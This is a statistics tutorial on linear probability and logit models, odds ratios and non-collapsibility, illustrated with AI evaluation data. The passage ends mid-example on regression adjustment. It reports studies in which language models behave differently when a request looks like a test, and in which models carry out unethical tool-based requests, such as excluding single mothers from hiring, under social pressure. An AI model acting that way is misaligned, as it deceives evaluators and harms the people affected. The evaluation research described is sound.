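# Linear and logit models for comparing binary outcomes in AI evaluations

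## Comparing two rates in an AI evaluation

The linear probability model and the logit model are the two standard regressions for a binary outcome, one that is either 1 or 0. The linear probability model is ordinary least squares applied to those ones and zeros, and it models the probability itself. The logit model, also called logistic regression, models the logarithm of the odds. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) cites a 1944 paper by Berkson as an early use of the logit.

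Linear and logit models are both used in AI evaluation because many evaluations have yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a language model refused a request or whether a safeguard held. Evaluators want to know how much the rate of an outcome changes with a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), another round of training, or a different language model.

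### The data

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint on how language models treat biology questions, ran 36 prompts about protein design under several system prompts. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused 15.0% of the time. With a system prompt that told it to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop a harmful biological agent, it refused 31.1% of the time. Each rate comes from 180 responses, five per prompt, so the model refused 27 times without a system prompt and 56 times with the restrictive one. Having no system prompt is the control condition, and the restrictive system prompt is the treatment.

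The five responses per prompt are repeated samples. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. The prompts also come in families of three. Weidener and colleagues gave each family one task and varied the protein, which belongs to a human, a serious pathogen, or the benchmark's most restricted class of organisms and toxins. Responses to the same prompt or family tend to resemble each other, so 180 of them provide less information than 180 unrelated responses would.

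Other evaluations have more layers. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines whether language models behave differently when a request looks like a test. It labels every response with its item (the underlying task), language model, framing, paraphrase and sample number. Each language model gives 840 responses, from 20 items, two paraphrases, three framings and seven samples of each combination.

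The ones and zeros depend on how responses are classified. In the system-prompt experiment, three language models acted as judges and sorted each response into one of five categories, from full compliance to "non-responsive". One judge repeatedly put long technical answers in the last category. If non-responsive answers count as refusals, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% under the restrictive one, and the effect changes sign. Weidener and colleagues read some of the affected responses, concluded that the judge had failed, and left the category out of the refusal count. They made that choice after seeing the data, but they disclose it and also publish the results with it included. Neither the linear nor the logit model can correct a classification error, because both take the ones and zeros as given.

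### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Take a single prompt, number i. It has some probability of drawing a refusal under the treatment, p_i(1), and some probability under the control, p_i(0). Statisticians call such a pair the potential outcomes of the unit. The effect of the treatment on that prompt is the difference between them, and the average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over a stated set of N prompts:

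ATE = (1/N) × Σ [ p_i(1) − p_i(0) ]

In a medical trial, half of this table is always missing, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The trial randomises patients so that the two groups are comparable on average. A language model can be run under both conditions. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT to simulate survey respondents. The treatment was adding current economic conditions to the prompt, and the researchers could run the same simulated respondent with and without them. An evaluator can do the same with every prompt in a benchmark, so assignment is seldom the hard part of an AI evaluation. In logs of real use, however, the groups may not be comparable, because the people who chose one language model may also have asked it different things.

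The evaluator can observe both halves of the table, but only with noise. A response is one draw from p_i(1), so five draws can only give an estimate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% for a prompt.

The average treatment effect depends on which prompts it is averaged over. Weidener and colleagues also gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a system prompt that identified the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher. On the 12 benign prompts, its refusal rate rose from 41.7% with no system prompt to 61.7%. On the other 24, it refused every time under both conditions. The average treatment effect is therefore 20 percentage points over the benign prompts and 6.7 over all 36.

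Evaluators also have to decide whether the set of prompts is the benchmark itself or the wider population it represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as separate targets. In a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to a broader population of similar ones. NIST notes in its announcement that evaluators often take the plain average of the question scores without making clear which one they are estimating. The average of differences in refusal rates has the same ambiguity.

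### When the treatment is a different language model

An evaluator can also use two language models as the two conditions and run both on the same prompts. The formula still holds, and it gives the difference that anyone who switches from one model to the other will see on those prompts. But this difference has no single cause, because language models differ in size, training data, safety training and whatever software the provider has placed around them.

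In the main *RefusalBench* comparison, for example, which covered 19 language models, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, after adjustment for the type of task and the level of biological risk. Weidener and colleagues attribute this difference to the access path rather than to how Anthropic trains its models, because 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason code and because most of those in the system-prompt experiment came back as content-filter notices from the provider's interface. That explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of refusals, since outsiders cannot run the models without the filter.

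The fewer ways two conditions differ, the fewer possible causes there are for a difference in their rates. Burnat and Davidson compared the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the base model from which it was made, so the two differ only in the later stages of training. Those stages still consist of three successive procedures, and comparing the rates doesn't show how much each one contributed. Even changing a single phrase can change two things at once. Their test framing used the words "internal safety evaluation", which they acknowledge both tells the model it is being tested and mentions safety.

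### The two regressions

Let y be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, let T be 1 under the treatment and 0 under the control, and let X be some other fact about the prompt, such as its level of risk. The linear probability model is

P(y = 1) = a + bT + cX

and the logit model, with p short for P(y = 1), is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = a + bT + cX

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. Software fits the linear model by least squares, choosing the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared differences between the ones and zeros and the fitted values. It fits the logit by maximum likelihood, choosing the a, b and c that maximize the product of p for every refusal and 1 − p for every answer, where p is the fitted probability that the response is a refusal. In general no formula gives these values directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it step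 by step.

With T as the only predictor, the two rates for DeepSeek R1 give these results:

| | Linear probability model | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.150 | −1.735 |
| b | 0.161 | 0.940 |
| Meaning of b | 16.1 percentage points more refusals | log-odds higher by 0.940, so odds multiplied by 2.56 |
| Fitted rate, control | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Fitted rate, treatment | 31.1% | 31.1% |

The odds of refusal are 27/153, or 0.176, under the control and 56/124, or 0.452, under the treatment. The odds ratio, which is the treatment odds divided by the control odds, is 2.56. In the logit model, a is the logarithm of the control odds and b is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

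Burnat and Davidson report that OLMo-3-Instruct refused 47.5% of the time under a neutral framing and 59.3% under the test framing, a difference of 11.8 points and a coefficient of 0.480 in their logit model. (The raw rates alone give 0.476; their model also includes a term for the paraphrase.) The coefficient is about half of DeepSeek R1's, but the difference in points is nearly three quarters of R1's, because the change in log-odds for a given difference in points depends on the two rates.

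The fitted rates in the table agree exactly because each regression has two free numbers, a and b, to match two observed rates. Ding derives the condition that the maximum-likelihood estimates must satisfy, which has nearly the same form as the condition for least squares. In both, the gaps between outcomes and fitted probabilities sum to zero over the whole data set and over the treated responses. When T is the only predictor, the two regressions therefore differ only in how they express the same pair of rates.

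Once X enters, the linear model adds the same number of percentage points to every prompt's probability, while the logit model multiplies every prompt's odds by the same factor. With a factor of 2.56, a prompt that draws a refusal 2% of the time in the control condition rises to 5%, and one that starts at 50% rises to 72%. Adding 16.1 points instead would take these prompts to 18% and 66%, and would take a prompt that starts at 90% to an impossible 106%.

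### Estimates and their errors

Every rate so far is an estimate, and another run of the same experiment would give a slightly different one. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that produces a range containing the true value in 95% of those repetitions. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

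The standard error of a rate r from n independent responses is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. For the difference between two independent rates, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives both formulas for language-model evaluations. For the DeepSeek R1 figures, the standard errors are 2.7 and 3.5 points for the two rates and 4.4 points for the difference, which gives an interval from 7.6 to 24.7 points. This interval is only a first approximation, because it treats 180 responses to 36 prompts as independent, which Miller warns against, and ignores that the same prompts appear in both conditions.

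What the imagined repetition repeats also matters. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. With n questions and K samples of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is then

( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

where Var(x) is the spread of the questions' true success rates and E[σ²] is the average noise in a single response. More samples per question shrink only the second term. In an example where the true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller finds that a second sample cuts the variance by a third and that no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who cares about these 36 prompts and no others can leave out Var(x), because a repetition would use the same prompts. One who wants to speak of protein-design prompts in general has to keep it, and can reduce it only by writing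 more prompts.

The linear probability model also needs a standard error that is robust to heteroskedasticity, which means unequal variance around the fitted line. The textbook standard error for least squares assumes that this variance is the same everywhere, but the variance of a binary outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.13 at DeepSeek R1's lower rate and 0.21 at its higher one. The robust standard error drops the assumption and uses the observed gaps between outcomes and fitted values. The two standard errors are practically the same when both conditions have the same number of responses and T is the only predictor. They can differ when the numbers are unequal or the model includes other predictors.

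### Two habits

Economists tend to start with the linear model and biostatisticians with the logit, while sociologists' views have changed. According to the online teaching text *Linear Probability Model*, many social scientists once learned that using the linear model was bad practice; some now prefer it in general, and others think that enthusiasm is overblown. Many AI evaluators use the logit, including Weidener and colleagues and Burnat and Davidson. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), an experiment on how prompt wording changes GPT-5's reading of academic citations, uses the linear model because its coefficients can be read directly as percentage points. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) fits logits and converts the results into percentage points.

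## Percentage points, odds ratios and the average effect

Much of the disagreement between users of the linear probability model and users of the logit is about which quantity to estimate. With the treatment as the only predictor, the two regressions fit the same rates, but the linear coefficient is the difference between those rates and the logit coefficient is their log odds ratio. The choice matters because differences in rates and odds ratios behave differently when an evaluator averages over many prompts or compares two language models, and the same set of effects can rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

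### Three ways to compare two rates

Write p(0) for the rate under the control and p(1) for the rate under the treatment. Three measures are in common use:

Risk difference = p(1) − p(0)

Risk ratio = p(1) / p(0)

Odds ratio = [ p(1) / (1 − p(1)) ] / [ p(0) / (1 − p(0)) ]

The word "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually an illness or a death. In an AI evaluation it means the rate of whatever the evaluator counts. The system-prompt experiment with DeepSeek R1 gives these values:

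| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, control | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Rate, treatment | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Risk difference | +16.1 points | −16.1 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.07 | 0.81 |
| Odds ratio | 2.56 | 0.39 |

The second column counts the opposite outcome in the same responses. This reverses the sign of the risk difference and turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, so an evaluator can count either outcome without losing information. The risk ratio lacks this symmetry. Refusals roughly doubled while non-refusals fell by a fifth, and an evaluator cannot calculate either change from the other without knowing the rates.

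The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio. When both rates are small, the two ratios are nearly equal, because 1 − p is close to 1. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give this as one of two reasons the odds ratio is popular. The other is that it is easy to calculate by exponentiating a logit coefficient. They add that researchers often read odds ratios as risk ratios even when the rates are large. When a rate rises from 50% to 90%, for example, the odds ratio is 9 but the risk ratio is 1.8.

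### Non-collapsibility

Suppose a benchmark has two groups of prompts, equal in size, and a new system prompt raises the refusal rate in both.

| | Control | Treatment | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5.0 | 9 |
| Group B | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
| All prompts | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The system prompt multiplies the odds by 9 in each half of the benchmark, from 1/9 to 1 in group A and from 1 to 9 in group B. Over all prompts, it multiplies them by 49/9, or about 5.4, from 3/7 to 7/3.

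The risk difference stays at 40 points for a simple reason. The overall rate under each condition is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share w of the prompts, and a difference of averages is the average of the differences:

Σ w p(1) − Σ w p(0) = Σ w [ p(1) − p(0) ]

The risk ratio needs different weights. If each group is weighted by its refusals under the control, the average is (0.10 × 5 + 0.50 × 1.8) / 0.60, which is the overall ratio of 2.3. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* defines a measure as collapsible when its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. The odds ratio is non-collapsible. It is 9 in both groups, so any weighted average is also 9, but the overall odds ratio is 5.4. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) gives the general rule that an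 analyst has to compute the overall odds ratio from the overall rates.

The overall odds ratio is closer to 1 than the odds ratio within each group because the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens towards 0 and 1. In the logit model, the treatment adds the same amount, log 9 or 2.20, to the log-odds of both groups. Under the control, the two groups have log-odds of −2.20 and 0. Their average of −1.10 corresponds to a probability of 25%, but the actual average rate is 30%. Under the treatment, the average log-odds of +1.10 corresponds to 75%, but the actual average rate is 70%. The actual rates are closer together than the probabilities obtained by averaging log-odds, so they give a smaller odds ratio.

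This change in the odds ratio is not confounding, which occurs when the treated and the untreated differ in something else that affects the outcome, for example when one system prompt gets the harder requests. Here each group makes up half of the benchmark under both conditions, so the rise from 30% to 70% is the new system prompt's effect on the benchmark. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, stressed that confounding and non-collapsibility should be kept apart, since either can change a coefficient when an analyst adds a covariate. Chance doesn't explain the change either. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the odds ratio changes in this way even in an ideal randomised trial, however large, whenever the added covariate predicts the outcome.

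Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*, work through the same odds ratios with 40 imaginary patients and conclude that 9 and 5.4 are answers to different questions. The 9 is a conditional odds ratio, which compares the conditions among units of the same group. The 5.4 is a marginal odds ratio, which compares the overall rates in a population split evenly between the two groups. The marginal odds ratio depends on that split. If group B were three times as large as group A, the overall rates would be 40% and 80% and the marginal odds ratio would be 6, while the risk difference would still be 40 points.

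A conditional odds ratio depends on which covariates are included, and as *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) observes, it changes when the statistical model does. Some unrecorded feature of the prompts may divide group A further into easy and hard requests, in which case the odds ratio of 9 is itself marginal, over an unknown mix of the two. Morris and colleagues reject the view that the conditional odds ratio is the real effect and the marginal one a blurred version of it.

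### How large the gap is

The gap between the two odds ratios grows with the strength of the treatment and covariate effects. In the simulations in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, the gap disappeared whenever either effect was absent. The gap hardly matters in Burnat and Davidson's experiment, because adding a term for the paraphrase barely changed the coefficient on the test framing.

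When effects are moderate, the gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios is moderate too. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* gives an example with a conditional odds ratio of 2.33 and a risk difference of 20 points in each of two groups. The control rates must then be 30% and 50%, and if the groups are equal in size, the marginal odds ratio is 2.25. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the control rates are further apart, at 18% and 62%. There, a conditional log odds ratio of 1 becomes a marginal one of 0.79, which means the odds ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

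A continuous covariate that varies widely changes the odds ratio more. Gilbert and Miratrix, in *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression*, simulated 100,000 subjects with a randomised treatment and a covariate that had practically no correlation with it. Adding the covariate raised the logit coefficient on the treatment from 0.62 to 1.01, and so the odds ratio from about 1.9 to 2.7. They call the smaller coefficient biased. Morris and colleagues object to that word, and avoiding it is safer because the two coefficients estimate different effects. The coefficient of 0.62 is too low for the effect among subjects with the same covariate value, but it is a good estimate of the effect on the overall odds, for which 1.01 would be too high.

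If the treatment has no effect in any group, the conditional and marginal odds ratios both equal 1 (*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2024). An evaluator who only wants to know whether a system prompt had any effect can therefore test either one, but the choice matters when estimating the size of the effect.

### Lumen-bench

The gap can be large in a published evaluation. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models carry out unethical workplace requests when they have the software tools to do it. It used 108 requests, such as one to exclude all single mothers from a hiring process, and gave each language model 21 ordinary tools, including one that filters job candidates. Every request came in five languages and six versions, five of which added a sentence of social pressure, such as "Legal already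 reviewed it". Every version ran under two system prompts. The "ethical" prompt told the language model to consider each request carefully and to refuse if it seemed unethical, illegal or harmful, and the "neutral" prompt left that instruction out. With 30 language models, this makes 194,400 trials. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether the tool calls carried out the harm.

The rate of harmful actions was 2.76% under the ethical system prompt and 13.64% under the neutral one. That is a risk difference of 10.9 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4.9 and an odds ratio of 5.6. Bonás and colleagues also fitted a logit model, in which the odds ratio for the neutral prompt is 11.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.54 to 20.10, which excludes 5.6.

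The regression has terms for the language, the ethical category of the request and the type of pressure, as well as model fixed effects, which give each language model its own intercept. It leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which never took a harmful action, but this explains very little of the gap. Among the other 27 language models, the two rates are about 3.1% and 15.2%, and the odds ratio is still between 5.6 and 5.7.

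Non-collapsibility explains nearly all of the gap between 11.47 and 5.6. The 27 language models differ widely in how often they take harmful actions. Over both system prompts together, the rate is 0.05% for GPT-5-mini and 46% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The 11.47 is the odds ratio between the two system prompts for the same language model, on requests of the same category, in the same language and under the same pressure. The 5.6 is the odds ratio between the two prompts for the panel as a whole.

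The two figures are compatible, because both can be calculated from the fitted logit. Maximum likelihood makes the fitted probabilities under each system prompt add up to the observed number of harmful actions. Apart from 32 trials lost to errors, every combination of language model, request, language and pressure appears under both prompts. Averaging the fitted probabilities over all these combinations, which is called standardisation, therefore gives the observed rates, and so the odds ratio of 5.6 to 5.7.

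The percentage-point change implied by an odds ratio of 11.47 depends on a language model's starting rate of harmful actions. The following examples assume that the ratio holds exactly within each language model and ignore the other covariates. GPT-4.1, with an overall rate of 1.5%, would go from about 0.25% under the ethical prompt to 2.75% under the neutral one, a rise of 2.5 points. Qwen3-14B would go from about 19% to 73%, a rise of 54 points. The average of such unequal effects is still meaningful because it gives the change in harmful actions across the panel, but hardly any single language model has an effect close to it.

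Bonás and colleagues write that the neutral prompt raises the odds of a harmful action "by an order of magnitude". This is correct for the conditional odds, which rise by a factor of 11.47, but harmful actions became only 4.9 times as common. Using odds instead of probabilities raises the factor from 4.9 to 5.6. Nearly all of the remaining increase comes from making comparisons within language models, categories, languages and pressures instead of across the whole panel. The regression also has no separate term for each of the 108 requests. If some requests within a category are much more likely than others to get a harmful action, adding these terms would probably raise the odds ratio further, even though the experiment would be the same.

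### Comparing coefficients from different regressions

This dependence on covariates makes it hard to compare odds ratios between papers. If one team fits a logit with a term for every language model and another fits one without those terms, their odds ratios for the same system prompt will differ even when their data match. Mood warned in a 2010 sociology article that researchers cannot safely compare logit coefficients across regressions with different covariates, or even across samples with the same covariates, because the coefficients also reflect unmeasured variation. Warnings like this persuaded some researchers to switch to the linear probability model.

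The blog post *Logistic regression is not fucked* separates two arguments in that literature. The first assumes that the binary outcome depends on a hidden continuous quantity. For example, a person votes when their propensity to vote passes a threshold. If a campaign raises turnout from 10% to 25%, it may have raised the average propensity, spread the propensities out so that more people pass the threshold, or lowered the threshold. The logit coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations. The post responds that researchers usually care about votes, not the propensity. The same response applies to most AI evaluations. An evaluator who wants to know how often a safeguard fails doesn't need to assume a hidden tendency to fail. The problem does arise, however, if an evaluator treats refusals as a sign of some general "cautiousness" in a language model.

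The second argument is non-collapsibility. The post replies that a logit coefficient describes what the analyst knows, and applies to cases where the covariates in the regression are known and nothing else is. This makes every coefficient interpretable, but the post concedes the main practical point, that comparing coefficients across regressions with different covariates is mostly uninformative. The linear probability model avoids this difficulty. If a covariate has the same distribution under both conditions, adding it leaves the model's treatment coefficient at the difference between the two rates, up to chance.

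### Which model was affected more

Evaluators often want to compare effects as well as measure them. Suppose a new system prompt raises the safeguard failure rate from 1% to 5% in language model A and from 30% to 40% in language model B.

| | Control | Treatment | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |

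The system prompt affected B more when measured in percentage points, but affected A much more when measured in odds. More data would not change either ranking, because the rates in the table are exact. The ranking depends on the scale, which is why epidemiologists specify the scale when they describe effect modification.

The requests in *Lumen-bench* show the same reversal. For requests about justice and discrimination, the neutral prompt raised the harmful-action rate from 4.83% to 21.23%. For requests about sycophancy (helping a user do something wrong because the user wants it), it raised the rate from 0.51% to 6.79%. The rise is 16.4 percentage points for justice and discrimination and 6.3 for sycophancy, but the odds ratios are 5.3 and 14.2. The justice and discrimination requests therefore seem to depend more on the ethical instructions when the effect is measured in percentage points,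 but less when it is measured as an odds ratio.

The difference in percentage points and the odds ratio agree on the direction of a single effect. They also agree on how to rank a treatment's effects in two language models if it helps one and harms the other, or does nothing in one of them. They can rank the effects differently when both have the same direction but the starting rates differ. If one group rises from 10% to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, both measures are the same in the two groups because the rates are symmetrical around one half. Apart from such symmetrical cases, when a treatment has an effect and the baselines differ, at most one of the two measures can be constant across groups.

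### Interaction terms in a logit model

Researchers usually put the question of unequal effects into a regression by adding an interaction term, which is the product of two predictors. Let M be 1 for language model B and 0 for A, with T as before. With F for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the logit is

P(y = 1) = F( a + bT + cM + dTM )

In a linear probability model with the same terms, d is the difference between the two risk differences, which is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points for the rates above. In the logit, d is the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds ratios, which is log(1.56 / 5.21) = −1.21. Norton and colleagues note that exponentiating d gives a ratio of odds ratios, which is neither a risk ratio nor an odds ratio.

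Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction effect on the probability generally differs from the effect of the interaction term alone, and can have the opposite sign. (The probit is a close relative of the logit, built on the normal distribution.) For two binary predictors, the interaction effect is a difference of differences:

F(a + b + c + d) − F(a + c) − F(a + b) + F(a)

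The system prompt raised the failure rate from 30% to 40% in model B and from 1% to 5% in the other model, so the rise was 6 percentage points larger in B. The logit interaction coefficient is nevertheless −1.21. A researcher who took the negative coefficient as evidence that the system prompt caused a smaller percentage-point rise in B would have the sign wrong.

The interaction effect can also be large when d is zero. If the odds ratio were 5.2 in both language models, B would go from 30% to 69%, a rise of 39 points, compared with 4 in A. If the regression has other covariates, the interaction effect also varies from prompt to prompt. For example, on prompts whose log-odds of failure are higher by 3 throughout, the original four coefficients give a rise from 17% to 51% in A and from 90% to 93% in B, so the interaction effect is −31 points. The same interaction coefficient therefore gives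 a positive effect on some prompts and a negative effect on others. The usual significance test applies only to the coefficient, so the effect on the probability has to be calculated separately.

The mistake was common. Norton and colleagues describe a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models. None of the articles interpreted the coefficient correctly. The blog Data Colada at one point ranked Ai and Norton's article as the tenth most cited economics paper of the century.

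*Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* replies that tests of these effects are not necessarily informative, and suggests ways to examine them without a test. Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, raises a different objection, about the difference-in-differences design. In this design, one group receives a treatment between two dates and the other does not, and the researcher uses the second group to infer what would have happened to the first without the treatment.

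Suppose the four failure rates in the example come from two dates, and B's developer updated it in between while A stayed the same. A's rate still rose from 1% to 5%, perhaps because users began to send different requests. If B's odds of failure would have risen by the same factor without the update, its rate would have reached 69%. It reached 40%, so the update lowered it by 29 points. Under this assumption, the effect of the update has the same sign as the interaction coefficient, and the +6 points from Ai and Norton's formula is not that effect. But an analyst who assumes equal changes in percentage points would expect B's rate to reach 34% without the update, and would conclude that the update raised it by 6 points. The logit and linear models therefore give the effect opposite signs. The four rates cannot show which assumption is right, but rates from earlier dates might, if A and B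 had moved in parallel on one of the two scales (log odds or percentage points).

Most comparisons of language models are simpler because the evaluator runs every model under both conditions and doesn't have to assume what would have happened in one of them. In these comparisons, Ai and Norton's warning applies in full to anyone who wants an answer in percentage points.

### The case for odds ratios

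A constant odds ratio can hold at every baseline because it never implies a rate above 100%. A constant risk difference or risk ratio would take some rates past that limit. For example, a language model that already fails 30% of the time cannot fail five times as often.

For this reason, many statisticians hope that the odds ratio will be roughly stable in practice, so that an evaluator could measure it in one setting and use it in another. For example, if DeepSeek R1 refuses 1% of requests in ordinary use, the odds ratio from the biology benchmark predicts a rise to 2.5% under the restrictive system prompt, which is more believable than the rise to 17.1% that the risk difference predicts.

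A conditional odds ratio may stay the same from one population to another, but whether it does is an empirical question. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that the marginal odds ratio generally depends on the whole distribution of the covariates, even when the conditional odds ratio is the same for everyone. An evaluator who applies a marginal odds ratio from a benchmark to real traffic therefore assumes that the covariates of the prompts have the same distribution in both.

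*Lumen-bench* gives a rough check. Across its 11 ethical categories, the risk difference between the two system prompts ranges from 6.1 to 16.4 points and tends to rise with the baseline. The odds ratio ranges from 4.2 to 14.2 and tends to fall with it. Neither is stable. Some of the variation in the odds ratio could come from non-collapsibility, because these are overall rates for 30 very different language models. That cannot be the whole explanation, though. If a conditional odds ratio of 11.47 held in every category, each category's marginal figure would have to lie between 1 and 11.47, and the one for sycophancy is 14.2. (It rests on only about 60 harmful actions under the ethical prompt, so it is not precise.)

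### The case for percentage points

A risk difference converts directly into a number of events. If a developer expects 100,000 requests like those in *Lumen-bench*, a difference of 10.9 points means about 10,900 more harmful actions under the neutral prompt. The developer can't calculate this number from the odds ratio of 11.47 without also knowing the baseline rates. The risk difference is also the average treatment effect, so the developer can average it over prompts, languages and language models, weighted by the proportions they expect, and get the correct overall effect.

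Morris and colleagues report the statistician Permutt's principle that an effect scale should be "linear in utility", meaning that an effect of 2 should be worth twice as much as an effect of 1, whatever would have happened under the control. Percentage points satisfy this principle when each failure does about the same harm. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% adds 4 failures per 100 requests and a rise from 30% to 40% adds 10, so the second rise is two and a half times as bad. Morris and colleagues don't treat the principle as decisive, and they recommend a compromise in each trial between ease of interpretation, closeness to the average benefit and the chance that the result carries over to other settings.

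Harm is not always proportional to the number of failures. Suppose an attacker needs only one success and can try as often as he likes, with the same chance each time. If the safeguard's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the average number of attempts he needs falls from 100 to 20. If it rises from 30% to 40%, the average only falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Against such an attacker, model A's rise from 1% to 5% is more serious, and the risk ratio, which is close to the odds ratio at low rates, describes it better than the difference of 4 points.

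A developer choosing a system prompt for a known stream of requests wants to know how many failures it will cause or prevent, and can work that out from the risk difference. A conditional odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change for prompts that are alike on a stated list of covariates, and it may help a researcher predict the effect at a new baseline. Few evaluators want the marginal odds ratio for its own sake. Whichever measure a paper favours, it should report the rate under each condition for every language model, because a reader can compute all three marginal measures from those rates but none of them from an adjusted odds ratio alone.

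## What linear regression estimates

When treatment is the only predictor in a linear probability model, its coefficient equals the difference between the two observed rates, whatever process generated the outcomes. The case for the model builds on this fact, and most objections concern regressions with covariates, where the algebra is less simple.

### The coefficient as a difference in rates

Least squares chooses a and b to minimise the sum of (y − a − bT)² over all responses. A control response has T = 0 and contributes (y − a)². A treated response contributes (y − a − b)². Writing m for a + b, the sum splits into two parts with no unknown in common:

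Σ_control (y − a)² + Σ_treated (y − m)²

Setting the derivative of the first part to zero gives Σ(y − a) = 0, so a is the mean of the control outcomes. The mean of ones and zeros is the rate of ones, r0. In the same way m is the treated rate, r1, and therefore

b = m − a = r1 − r0

This derivation assumes nothing about the shape of a curve, the distribution of errors or the independence of responses. Interpreting b as an estimate of the average treatment effect also requires the two sets of responses to be comparable. An evaluator can ensure this by running every prompt equally often under both conditions or by assigning prompts to conditions at random. The expected value of r1 is then the average of p_i(1) over the prompts, the expected value of r0 is the average of p_i(0), and their difference is the average treatment effect.

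### The HC2 standard error

HC2, one of several versions of robust standard errors, divides each squared residual by 1 − h, where h is the response's leverage, or its weight in its own fitted value. The fitted value for a treated response is the treated rate, which is the average of n1 responses, so each has leverage 1/n1.

Among the n1 treated responses, n1·r1 are ones with a residual of 1 − r1, and n1(1 − r1) are zeros with a residual of −r1. Their squares add up to

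n1·r1(1 − r1)² + n1(1 − r1)r1² = n1·r1(1 − r1)

Dividing by 1 − 1/n1 turns this into n1²·r1(1 − r1)/(n1 − 1). Each treated response enters b with a weight of 1/n1, so the variance carries a factor of 1/n1², which cancels the n1². The control responses work the same way, and the result is

HC2 variance of b = r1(1 − r1)/(n1 − 1) + r0(1 − r0)/(n0 − 1)

This standard error differs from the usual formula for two independent rates only in using n − 1 instead of n. The change corrects for residuals being slightly too small when they are measured from the sample's own rate. For DeepSeek R1, with 180 responses per condition, it raises the standard error from 4.36 to 4.37 percentage points. With 10 responses per condition, the increase would be about 5%. Neither formula accounts for similarity between repeated responses to the same prompt, which requires a clustered standard error.

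### Adding covariates

Suppose a developer tests a new system prompt on live traffic and assigns each request at random to the old prompt or the new one. By chance, one prompt may get more of the difficult requests. Analysts add covariates to the regression to correct for such imbalances and make the estimate more precise.

In *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* and a companion paper, Freedman (2008) warned that adjustment can make estimates worse. His analysis of least squares does not assume that the regression model is true. It treats each subject's two potential outcomes as fixed and random assignment as the only source of chance. Lin (2012), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, summarises three of Freedman's findings. Adjustment can make the estimate less precise even in large samples, the textbook standard error can be wrong,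 and the adjusted estimate is biased in small samples. Freedman concluded that "randomization does not justify the assumptions behind the OLS model", and he wrote a similar critique of logistic regression.

An example shows how precision can fall. Half of the requests are routine and half are borderline. The new system prompt raises the refusal rate on routine requests from 10% to 50% and leaves the rate on borderline requests at 50%, so the average treatment effect is 20 points. The developer assigns a random tenth of requests to the new prompt. The additive model, a + bT + cX, with X equal to 1 for a borderline request, uses one coefficient, c, for the gap between the two types under both prompts. The actual gap is 40 points under the old prompt and zero under the new one. Since nine tenths of the responses come from the old prompt, the estimate of c is about 36 points.

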